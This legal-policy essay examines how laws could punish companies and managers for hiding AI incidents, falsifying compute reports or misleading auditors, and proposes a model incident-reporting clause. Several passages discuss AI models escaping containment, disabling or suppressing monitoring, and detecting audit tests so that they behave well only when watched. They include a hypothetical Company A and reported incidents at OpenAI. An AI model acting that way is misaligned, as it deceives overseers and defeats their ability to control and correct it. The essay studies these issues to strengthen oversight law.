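The best-known prosecution for hiding a computer incident was that of Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor whom Uber hired as its security chief in 2015 (*United States v. Sullivan*, Ninth Circuit, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security after a breach in 2014, and Sullivan testified about how the company encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers got in again by a similar route and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

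Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's "bug bounty", a programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

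In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge imposed three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an employee without such a duty can commit obstruction by staying silent. Uber admittedly had a duty, and the judges were sure that any jury that convicted Sullivan must have found that he caused Uber to breach it. They also held that the agreement with the hackers could not retroactively make their intrusion lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security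 officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

The case would not help much in prosecuting Company A. Sullivan did much more than keep quiet, and Company A was not under investigation when its model escaped and had no other person's felony to hide.

Two executives of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers in California, knew that the machines were catching fire and waited at least six months to tell the product safety regulator. In 2023 a jury acquitted them of fraud and conspiracy but convicted them of failing to report, the first such convictions of individuals under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In June 2025 they received 38 and 40 months in prison. The prosecutors did not have to prove that the delay had caused any particular fire. Failing to report can therefore be a serious crime on its own if a statute defines the duty clearly and the accused knowingly and wilfully breaches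 it.

### Companies that would rather not know

The main objection is that punishing companies for not reporting incidents gives them a reason not to look for them. OpenAI's alert of 27 June existed because the company had a monitoring tool. A developer without one would have learned nothing that day and would have had nothing to report under any of these laws. Careful developers would face the most duties and leave the most evidence against themselves. Their lawyers might advise staff to discuss strange model behaviour by telephone and write as little as possible.

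California's law already has this weakness. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they do of the risks from using models internally, but they choose which assessments to do. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

AI developers can also train away the warning signs, which the operator of a chemical plant cannot do. If a company must report every escape it detects, it has a reason to train its models until its monitors detect none. The models may have stopped trying to escape, or they may have learned to escape undetected.

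### Making it cheaper to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows how a lower penalty can persuade offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose Company A's poor containment broke a safety rule that carries a $100 million penalty, and the authority would find out 30% of the time if the company said nothing. Saying nothing would cost the company $30 million on average. If companies that report themselves pay $29 million, Company A does better to report. Poor containment still costs it almost as much, but the authority learns of every escape instead of 30% of them, and spends nothing looking for them.

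The $29 million offer fails if the company can hide the evidence. If it could cut the chance of detection to 10% by spending $5 million on wiping records, hiding would cost $15 million on average (a tenth of the $100 million penalty, plus the $5 million). The authority could lower its offer to $14 million, but that would halve what the company pays for poor containment. Alternatively, failing to report could be a separate offence with its own $150 million penalty. If the authority proved both breaches 10% of the time, hiding would cost $30 million on average (a tenth of $250 million, plus the $5 million), so accepting the $29 million offer would again cost less than hiding.

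Companies fear losing business as well as being fined. If a report cost Company A $20 million in lost business, the discounted fine would have to be below $10 million. California and Illinois reduce that cost by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws. A drawback of this secrecy is that California's law also doesn't let officials share the reports with other developers that have the same weakness.

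Evidence from environmental law supports combining threats and rewards. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US programme under which companies disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if their state gave immunity for violations they disclosed.

Aviation protects people who report near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report a mistake to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lesson. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation but normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots must report accidents to investigators.

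An AI law could copy that division by requiring reports of actual escapes and protecting voluntary reports of near misses, but it could not offer the same anonymity. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could often guess which one had filed a report.

ControlAI's British draft leaves the details of its self-reporting regime for accidents to ministers. Under clause 23, the regime must also reduce liability for someone who helps to expose another person's offence before coming under investigation, as competition authorities do for cartel members. The timing is flawed because the offences would take effect three months after the law passed, but ministers would have six months to write the regulations. For up to three months, a developer that had an accident could face a life sentence with no promise of leniency for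 admitting it.

None of these rewards affects a company that has deliberately avoided learning about incidents. Criminal law partly addresses this through wilful blindness. The Supreme Court's test, from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who switches off the monitoring tool after its first alert could meet that test, but one who never bought the tool probably could not. The Institute for Law & AI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years. A civil penalty suits a breach of those duties, because what counts as reasonable will keep changing.

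### Self-incrimination and free speech

A duty to report may force people to reveal their own wrongdoing. In *California v. Byers* (1971), a driver argued that he could not be punished for leaving the scene of an accident, because stopping to give his name would have helped incriminate him. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The leading opinion stressed that the law applied to all drivers, most of whom commit no crime when they have an accident, and required only a name and address.

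Three years earlier, in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court had refused to let the government punish a gambler for not registering with the tax authorities. Nearly every state banned gambling, so registering amounted to a confession. Requiring frontier developers to report incidents is closer to *Byers*, because training a large model is legal and an escape is not normally a crime. If Congress banned advanced AI development, an individual required to report it would have a much stronger claim to the privilege against self-incrimination.

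The required-records rule also favours the government. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Court let prosecutors use sales records that a fruit wholesaler had to keep under wartime price controls. Later decisions limited the rule to records that serve a regulatory purpose, that businesses customarily keep, and that have some public character. Logs of safety incidents would probably qualify once a statute required them. In any case, a company has no right to silence in the United States, whether it must report an incident or hand over records in an audit. The law can avoid most disputes by placing the duty to report on the company and barring prosecutors from using a report against the employee who wrote it, unless the report was false.

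The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, but much less tolerant of rules that require opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports were confidential. A duty to report behaviour that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is easier to challenge than a duty to report that a model entered a particular server on a particular day, because the developer has to give an opinion about its own product rather than state a fact.

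AI disclosure laws are already being challenged in court. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. President Trump's December 2025 order told officials to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to report information, so the federal government could also challenge a duty to report incidents as compelled speech.

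### A model clause

The clause below uses observable events and keeps the crime separate from honest lateness.

1. A frontier developer must report each of these events to the authority, whether or not anyone is hurt:
   - (a) one of its models gains unauthorised access to a computer, account or network outside the environment assigned to it;
   - (b) one of its models disables or deceives the developer's monitoring, unless this happens inside a test designed to provoke it;
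   - (c) someone copies or alters the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
   - (d) a model's hacking, help with a weapon or escape from control contributes materially to a death or serious injury.
2. The report is due 72 hours after an employee responsible for safety or security learns facts that would lead a competent person in that job to believe the event has happened. It may be incomplete, but the developer must update it.
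3. The developer must maintain reasonable means of detecting these events and keep the evidence for five years. A breach of this paragraph, or a late report, carries a civil penalty.
4. A developer commits an offence if it knows that an event has happened and deliberately fails to report it on time. So does anyone who knowingly causes that failure. Deliberately avoiding confirmation of an event that one believes highly probable counts as knowledge.
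5. Prosecutors may not use a report against the individual who made it, except to prove that it was false.
6. A developer that reports on time pays a reduced penalty for any unintentional breach the report reveals. If it voluntarily reports a near miss, it pays none.

Paragraph 1(a) covers the escape of Company A's model even though nobody was hurt and the model was being tested. The staff who shut the model down knew that it had reached outside computers, so the company had 72 hours from that moment to report the escape. If a manager then decided to tell nobody, both the manager and the company are guilty under paragraph 4. If an engineer had seen only some odd network traffic and blamed a faulty script, the company might owe a civil penalty, but nobody would have committed a crime. It would be a crime if the engineer suspected an escape and the manager, sharing the suspicion, ended the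 investigation so that there would be nothing to report.

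## Should the company, its managers or its auditors be liable?

A developer should be liable when someone acting for it commits an oversight offence. A manager should be liable for taking part, or for neglecting a duty that the law assigned to them personally. Auditors should face prosecution only for certifying what they know to be false. These rules leave a gap when several employees each know part of the truth, or when the only deception came from the AI model, because there may be nobody with a guilty mind.

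### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company cannot know or intend anything, so courts attribute a person's mental state to it. American federal courts can use any employee's. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid a customer illegal rebates. A company is now generally guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels even though its purchasing agent had acted against instructions. If a junior engineer wiped logs to protect the company from auditors, the company would be guilty even if its written policy forbade the deletion.

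British courts used to hold a company criminally liable only if its "directing mind", usually a director or top executive, had committed the offence. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), prosecutors could almost never meet this test in a large company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, committed by their senior managers, but obstructing an AI inspector would not normally have counted as an economic crime.

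Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 17* replaced that rule on 29 June 2026 and covers every criminal offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Company A's head of training would probably qualify, whatever their job title, but the junior engineer would not.

The new rule probably closes the gap that let Olympus escape prosecution for misleading its auditor, at least when a senior manager tells the lie. In Britain, an AI law that names the developer would cover a junior employee's lie only if it also made that employee's knowledge count as the company's.

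The two countries may also differ on whether a company is liable when a manager wipes logs to hide his private cryptocurrency mining. An American court would probably acquit the company, because he acted only for himself. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks a British company can be guilty even when it is the victim of the manager's crime, but another firm, Travers Smith, considers this untested. A good compliance programme is no defence under section 250, though prosecutors may decide not to charge a company that has one.

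### When nobody knows the whole picture

Suppose one engineer at Company A knows about the second run but has never seen the compute report. The compliance officer who files the report has heard only of the first run, so the report is false even though nobody has lied. A script then deletes the old logs on schedule.

An American prosecutor could try to combine the employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. But in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury combine innocent employees' knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

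The second decision is the better guide for an offence of deception. Combining what Company A's staff knew may show that the company had the facts, but not that anyone meant to hide them. Section 250 doesn't allow knowledge to be combined in this way either, because one senior manager must have committed the offence. Britain also has an offence of failing to prevent fraud, but it applies only if someone has committed a fraud.

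Company A should therefore not be convicted of lying, but it could owe a civil penalty for failing to keep a complete register of its training runs. If an executive had deliberately kept the two employees apart so that the report would omit the second run, a prosecutor could charge that executive. The law can make honest confusion less likely by giving one manager the job of collecting the facts.

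### Four ways to reach a manager

Prosecutors usually have to prove that a manager took part in the crime, for example by ordering it or helping. Many British statutes also make a company officer liable for consenting to the company's offence or conniving at it, which means knowing about it and letting it happen, and some extend this to neglect. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes such a rule for certain offences under the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates internet platforms. Proof of participation is the fairest basis for a prison sentence, but requiring it tends to convict whoever was closest to the act, as the sentences after the Upper Big Branch explosion showed.

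American food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company president for shipping mislabelled and substandard drugs, without proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. Park said he had left the matter to capable subordinates, but the Court held him liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

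Park paid a fine of only $250, but the doctrine can lead to prison. Two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated. Such a rule would suit a minor offence of failing to keep training logs. It should not apply to lying, because a chief executive could then go to prison for a lie she had no way to detect.

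When an executive signs a certification, a jury can judge a particular person on a particular statement. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. The prosecutor must still prove that the signatory knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive charged under the provision. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

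Certification may still help before any trial, because an executive who has to sign will ask subordinates for evidence. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires signatures from the lead auditor and the lead verifier but not from any manager at the developer. Company A's managers could therefore supply the false information while only outsiders had to certify the results.

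When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands information from a company, *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 103* (2023) lets it require the company to name a responsible senior manager. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 110* (2023), that manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from unlawfully failing to answer, lying or destroying the information, if the company then does so. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. Managers have a defence if they did not know the company had named them.

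Ofcom decides case by case whether a company must name someone, partly on the company's record of cooperation. Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* says the company must then name one individual, not a team. Ofcom has also fined companies for ignoring its demands for information. Its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports a £600,000 fine on Youngtek Solutions, partly for failing to answer such a demand.

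*The Online Safety Bill* (2023), from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, called this approach unconventional before it became law and asked whether Britain would become the riskiest place in the world to be a compliance officer. A company could name someone who takes the blame but cannot make engineers hand over their logs. The statute guards against this by requiring the named manager to be someone who can reasonably be expected to ensure compliance. An AI law could also give that manager the right to see every training record and to report obstruction directly to the authority.

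British ministers could extend the scheme to some AI companies without a new Act. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets them apply the Online Safety Act, including Ofcom's information powers, to AI services that generate illegal content or help people commit certain serious crimes. They must report on their progress by the end of 2026 unless they have already proposed regulations. The power does not cover reports about training compute or a model's escape from a test.

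For frontier developers, the best approach is to name a manager and have that manager sign the compute and incident reports. The manager would face prison for knowingly signing a false report and a lighter penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to check it.

### Guilt by partial responsibility

ControlAI's British draft goes much further. Under section 22, an individual is guilty if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for an offence by another person, including a company, or if they take part in activities that contribute to it. The rule covers both the two-year concealment offence and the main offences, which can carry life sentences.

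The accused has a defence only by showing all of the following:

- no intention of taking part in activities that might contribute to an offence;
- no reasonable way of knowing that the activities might do so;
- all reasonable steps to avoid taking part in such activities.

Suppose a manager at Company A tells an engineer to run a routine clean-up script, and the engineer does not know that it will delete records the government needs. Section 19 of the draft punishes the manager only if he intended to conceal information. But section 22 could make the engineer guilty without that intention, because she contributed to his offence. To be acquitted, she would have to show that she took all reasonable steps to avoid an offence she could not have known about. A court might decide that no steps were reasonable in her position, but the draft does not specify this.

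Under section 17, judges must consider an offender's role and seniority when sentencing for the main offences. That might shorten the engineer's sentence in such a case, but it would not prevent her conviction.

The table applies each rule to four people at Company A, assuming that the company has committed the offence.

| Rule | Engineer who unknowingly ran the script | Manager who ordered the deletion | Safety chief who signed without checking | Chief executive who never asked |
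|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal participation | No | Yes | Only if wilfully blind | Only if wilfully blind |
| Responsible officer | No | Yes, with authority to prevent it | Yes, with authority to prevent it | Probably |
| Certification | No | Only if the manager signed | Only if the chief knew it was false | Only if the executive knowingly signed |
| Named manager | No | Only if named | Yes, if named | Only if named |
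| ControlAI, section 22 | Yes, without the full defence | Yes | Yes, without the full defence | Probably, without the full defence |

### Who should have to prove the defence?

Under the draft, the accused must "show" the defence. A British court would normally read this as a legal burden, so the accused would have to prove the defence more likely than not. If the jury thought it equally likely that the engineer could or could not have known what the script did, it would have to convict her. Under the lighter evidential burden, the accused only has to point to some evidence for the defence, and the prosecutor must then disprove the defence. *Part 11 Supplementary and general* of the Online Safety Act applies this lighter burden to named managers.

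The House of Lords considered both kinds of burden in 2004. Peter Sheldrake had been convicted of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, he argued that it was unfair to make him prove that he had been unlikely to drive. The judges heard his case with that of a man charged with belonging to a banned organisation, who had a defence if he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the organisation's activities since.

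LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004), a summary by an association of London criminal solicitors, records that the Lords upheld the legal burden in the driving case but imposed only an evidential burden in the terrorism case. Drunk drivers are an obvious danger, Sheldrake knew best what he intended to do, and the maximum sentence was three months in prison. The terrorism offence carried up to ten years, and an innocent man might be unable to prove that he had not taken part in a secretive group's activities.

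Supporters of placing the legal burden of proof on developers accused of AI offences can point out that developers choose to do dangerous work and that they hold most of the evidence. British employers already have to prove that they did everything reasonably practicable to protect their workers. A developer that must prove it took precautions also has a reason to keep records of them.

This argument is persuasive for the company but weak for the engineer. If Company A dismissed her, she might lose access to the messages that would prove her innocence, while investigators could still demand them. Because the main offences carry a possible life sentence, a court would probably read section 22 as imposing only an evidential burden for them. The outcome is harder to predict for the two-year concealment offence.

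An evidential burden would not fully protect the engineer, because the prosecutor could defeat her defence by disproving any one part of it. Making each part a separate defence would help her but also excuse a negligent executive who did not intend to break the law. It would be simpler to make the prosecutor prove knowledge against everyone except the named manager. A company facing only a civil penalty could bear the legal burden of proving that it took reasonable precautions.

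### Auditors who sign false reports

An auditor who notices the gap in Company A's logs and still certifies the records as complete deceives the authority as much as the company does. The FRONTIER Act forbids licensed verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations or omissions in their reports, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

The sanction for verifiers is losing their licence. The Commerce Department's regulations would have to provide for revocation when a verifier fails to meet its obligations, though they could also allow corrective action. Revocation would ruin a firm that only does verification, and officials may hesitate to use it if there are few verifiers. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies after its conviction, and the Supreme Court's reversal could not revive the firm.

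The bill also bars lawsuits against the licensed verifier that assessed a frontier model if the model causes a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If a verifier knowingly approved a dangerous model that then destroyed $50 billion of property without injuring anyone, the property's owners could not sue the verifier.

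Without some immunity, few firms would take on verification work, because a verifier might earn a few million dollars from an audit and face claims for billions. But honest verifiers do not need immunity for knowingly false reports. The immunity should end whenever a verifier knowingly makes a false report that contributes to the loss, whether the loss is an injury or damaged property.

The immunity covers only claims for loss, so it does not prevent prosecution. Verifiers must send their reports to the Commerce Department, and a knowing lie in one would probably be a crime under section 1001. The annual compliance auditor, however, reports to the developer, and the bill does not specifically ban false statements by that auditor. A prosecutor would have to show that the auditor knowingly caused a false statement to reach the government.

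A specific offence of knowingly certifying a false audit should therefore cover both. Carelessness should lead to civil penalties or professional discipline, because auditors who fear prison for missing a hidden run may refuse the work or qualify every conclusion. British law punishes a financial auditor who knowingly or recklessly signs a misleading report, but only with a fine.

### When only the model deceives

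Now suppose that Company A's model detects the auditors' tests and behaves well in them, but gives dangerous help to customers. Nobody at the company trained it to do this or knows about it. The auditors have reached a false conclusion, though no person has deceived them.

Prosecutors cannot attribute an AI model's behaviour to the company as they would an employee's. Section 250 defines a senior manager as an individual, and American courts base corporate liability on the conduct of human employees and agents. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Florida's attorney general as saying that a chatbot used by a gunman would face a murder charge "if that bot were a person". Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI, which runs the chatbot, could itself be criminally liable.

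A legislature could make the company responsible for what its model does, regardless of anyone's intent. In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. RPC notes that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the final Act gives ministers the power to do so. A similar offence for misleading an audit would be unfair to a developer that had tested its model carefully and told the auditors everything it found.

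A duty to disclose known test failures is fairer. Before an audit, Company A would have to tell the auditors about any test in which its staff saw the model hide an ability, falsify its own records, or behave materially differently when it appeared to recognise that it was being tested. If this happened in 6 of 200 trials, the company would have to disclose all six, even if its engineers blamed a glitch. The auditors could then design tests that the model was less likely to recognise. A manager who knew of the duty and deliberately withheld the results would commit an offence, and the prosecutor would not have to prove why the model behaved as it did. The duty should also cover earlier versions of the model, or the company could keep training until the visible failures stopped and report only the final result.

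The FRONTIER Act does part of this. A developer's published report must include the results of risk assessments made under its own safety framework, so the company could not knowingly leave out failures found in those assessments. The report does not have to include informal tests outside the framework. The bill also requires an incident report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It has no equivalent category for a model that deceives only the auditor.

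Someone might discover the deception months after an honest audit. The bill requires a licensed verifier to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds. Developers should have a matching duty to tell the verifier about new evidence. Company A would then commit no crime by relying on the original audit, but its managers could commit one if they learned the truth and left the audit uncorrected.

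A disclosure duty cannot cover a failure that nobody has noticed. It also gives Company A a reason to run fewer tests, so the authority should require a minimum set of tests and let auditors add their own. If the model deceives everyone despite those tests, nobody has committed an oversight offence. Once someone discovers the deception, the government could still suspend a sufficiently dangerous model by an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, without proving that anyone is guilty.

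## Why are these offences hard to prosecute?

A prosecution of Company A could fail at any stage. Nobody may notice the second run, the authority may lack the power to demand the surviving evidence, a jury may doubt what the manager intended, or the government may prefer to settle. By early December 2026, California had sued one frontier developer and the European Commission had questioned two, but neither had punished a developer for obstructing its inquiries.

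### Noticing the hidden run

Company A's second run used 20,000 chips for about 72 days. Sales records would show how many chips the company bought and when, but not what it did with them.

Electricity bills are more useful. Chips of this kind draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their servers and cooling. The run needed about 28 megawatts and used about 48 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 18,000 British homes use in a year. The supplier will have a record of a load that size. However, answering customers' questions also takes a lot of power, and the company can say it was using the chips for that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that detect tampering and send their readings to an inspector, but notes that these meters cannot show what the chips were computing.

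Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so they are most useful for finding undeclared data centres. If Company A used a data centre the authority already knew about, images taken before and during the training run would look much the same. A cloud provider's records of chip-hours are better evidence of the run, but they do not show which model the customer trained.

Only people inside the company can easily supply that last fact. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find secret AI projects. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the EU's AI Office has opened an inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing or gagging employees who warn the attorney general, but it covers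 only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed the electricity bills, for example, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The FRONTIER Act would let the public submit incident reports, but it does not protect employees who do so.

An anonymous tip can start an investigation, but a criminal trial usually needs a witness whom the defence can question. An engineer who would send a tip may not be willing to testify.

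The available estimates of detection rates come from other corporate crimes. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. It compares the frauds that came to light at Arthur Andersen's former clients with those exposed at other companies. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors when the firm collapsed in 2002, and the new auditors had strong reason to look hard. For American price-fixing, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. At 15% a year, about 39% of cartels would be caught within three years.

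A hidden training run might be easier to find than a cartel, because there are few frontier developers and their data centres are enormous. But a cartel's customers may complain about prices, whereas nobody outside Company A has lost anything from the hidden run.

### Demanding the evidence

Even if an engineer tips off the authority, it still needs the company's emails, invoices and remaining logs. Judging by the first Californian case, getting them can take a long time.

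California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI later that month and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests, but Bonta's office says it did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. No court has ruled on these claims.

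SB 53 has no penalty for answering a subpoena with too little detail. The state can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or it can sue and use discovery, the stage of a civil case in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery would probably end if the parties settled.

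According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit brings one claim under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It does not rely on SB 53's penalty clause. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more.

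SB 53 has produced little visible enforcement. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general had announced no SB 53 penalty by early December. The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public, because the state's first annual totals are not due until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

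In principle, the European Commission is better placed, since it can fine a company for an incomplete answer without first suing it. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) says that some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December, though that could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

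This slow start is partly deliberate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Providers also generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The FRONTIER Act would leave American federal officials in a weaker position than either. The Commerce Department official who receives incident reports would have no power to subpoena documents or question staff. Unless later regulations require more, a report has to state little more than the date, why the event qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. The bill provides no money for the work. It entitles licensed verifiers to access at the largest developers, so they could investigate an incident there, but smaller developers would not have a verifier.

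Critics contrast AI incidents with air crashes, which the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate with subpoenas. In 2022 the United States created a weaker body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. The government disbanded it in January 2025 while it was studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

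Federal prosecutors could still use a grand jury to demand Company A's records if they suspected a false statement or the destruction of evidence. But they would first need a reason to suspect either, and a three-line incident report may not provide one.

#### People who can read the logs

Even an authority with full legal powers needs staff who understand what the company hands over. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff at about the same time, but no legal power to carry out inspections.

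California started later. In November 2025 the attorney general was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that he was still building the programme three months later.

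Governments compete with the companies they supervise for people who can evaluate AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, urges California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. By the time it appeared, one contributor had joined the state office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic and a third had joined OpenAI.

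Regulators can reduce their dependence on company staff by running tests themselves. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. These would help the Commission judge what Company A's model can do, but not how much compute went into it.

### Proving what the manager meant

Say the investigators obtain the electricity bills, some chip invoices and an engineer's recollection that the company trained the old model further. The prosecutor has to show that the second run took place, that the manager knew about it when the company filed its figure, and that he wiped the logs to keep them from the auditors. Suppose the evidence makes the first point 95% likely, the second 90% likely if the first is true, and the third 85% likely if both are. The chance that all three are true is

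0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73.

That is enough for a civil penalty but not for a conviction.

The model's performance may be some evidence. If it performs much better than a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations should, the company may have trained it for longer than it admits, and Scher's methods include tests for unexplained gains. But Company A's expert can attribute the gain to better algorithms or data. Developers do improve their methods quickly, so a jury that hears two qualified experts disagree will struggle to be sure. An invoice or a dated message about the second run would be stronger evidence than either expert's opinion.

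AI agents give companies a new defence in obstruction cases. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Company A could say that one of its agents deleted the logs. The prosecutor would have to rule that out, for instance with records of who approved the deletion script, but those records may have been on the same machines as the logs.

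#### Making missing records count

A standing duty to keep training logs would let the authority impose a civil penalty as soon as it found the logs missing, regardless of who deleted them. The authority could then spend its time on the harder question of intent.

Preservation notices help prove intent because they show that a particular person was told to keep records on a particular date. A manager who signs for a notice and deletes logs the next day cannot easily call the deletion routine. After the Hugging Face breach, the attorneys general of 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents and protect staff who report wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Their letter is not a court order, but it would make any later deletion look much worse.

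Another proposal in Scher's catalogue is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign each declaration. If the signatories of Company A's compute report included the heads of training, finance and data-centre operations, the prosecutor could question all three about the missing run, and each would have had a reason to check the report before signing.

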